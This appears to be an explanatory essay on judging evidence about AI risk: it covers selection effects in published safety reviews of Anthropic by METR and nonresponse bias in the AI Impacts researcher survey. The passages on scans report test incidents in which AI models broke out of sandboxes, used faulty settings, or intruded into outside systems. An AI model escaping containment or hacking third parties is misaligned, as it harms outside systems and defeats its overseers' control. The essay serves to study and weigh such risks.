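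Like the seller's willingness to hide a failed test, a company's willingness to withhold an unfavourable assessment doesn't by itself weaken a favourable one, provided the company made only one assessment. But a favourable assessment is weaker evidence if the assessors soften their conclusions to make sure of publication. Suppose an honest assessment would be favourable in 80% of low-risk cases and 40% of high-risk cases, a likelihood ratio of 2. If softening raises the high-risk figure to 60%, the ratio drops to 1.33.

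Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After its comments, METR changed some wording and part of its methodology but kept its conclusions. This rules out one kind of interference with this review, but it can't show whether a harsher review would have been published. METR also worked only from Anthropic's own internal document.

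The rule has since changed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff now have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. If METR publishes nothing under these terms, outsiders will have less reason to suspect a veto. A favourable assessment will also deserve more weight, mainly because the assessors can look for problems that the company didn't write down.

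A reassuring result may also cover only some of the relevant cases. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it scanned recent internal tests of unreleased models and found none in which a model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. This claim covers only tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools. The publicly disclosed intrusions took place in Irregular's environments, where models already had internet access and did not need to break out. The scan did find faulty settings that models had used, but none led to a breach of outside systems.

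METR (2026) says that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its tests, and promises a more detailed update. The clean scan is reassuring evidence even if such scans miss some incidents. If the scan catches three incidents in four, like Anthropic's first search, and there was a 20% chance that METR had had one, a clean result lowers that chance to about 6%.

### Researchers who don't answer

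People invited to take a survey decide whether to report their opinions. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. Its 2023 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

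The opinions of the other 85% are missing. If their silence is unrelated to those opinions, the respondents represent everyone. But worried researchers might be keener to take part, or busy sceptics might see no point in responding.

Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are worried about catastrophe and 750 aren't. If 24% of the worried researchers respond (60 people) and 12% of the others do (90 people), the overall response rate is 15%. Worried researchers then make up 40% of respondents, compared with 25% of those invited.

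In general, if a proportion s of respondents are worried, and worried researchers are k times as likely to answer as the others, the proportion of all researchers who are worried is

s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s at 40%, this gives 25% when k is 2 and 57% when k is 1/2. Without any assumption about k, a 15% response rate means the true figure could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the non-respondents were worried, to 91%, if all of them were.

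These extremes aren't plausible, but the formula also shows how much bias it would take to change a conclusion. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to answer AI Impacts' survey, its 38% to 51% would fall to about 23% to 34%. They would have to be five and a half times as likely to answer for even the lower figure to fall to 10%. The survey is therefore much better evidence that a substantial minority of researchers took the risk seriously in 2023 than it is for any exact percentage.

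AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection bias by paying participants and saying little in the invitation about the survey's content. People who don't know the topic can't decide whether to take part based on their views about it, although they can still guess it from the organisation's name or stop partway through.

Another common check compares respondents with everyone invited on known characteristics, such as country, seniority or number of citations. If senior researchers answered less often, analysts can give their answers more weight. But this corrects the result only if, among researchers with the same recorded characteristics, the worried and the unworried were equally likely to answer. This is the missing-at-random condition, and the answers received can't confirm it. Respondents could match the whole field in age, country and citations and still include too many worried people.

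A better check is to follow up with some of the people who didn't answer. In the example with 1,000 researchers, 850 didn't reply, and 190 of them, or 22%, are worried. If the survey team picked 100 of the 850 at random and persuaded nearly all of them to answer, perhaps with a larger payment, it would find about 22 who were worried. Weighting the original respondents at 15% and this group at 85% would bring the estimate back to 25%.
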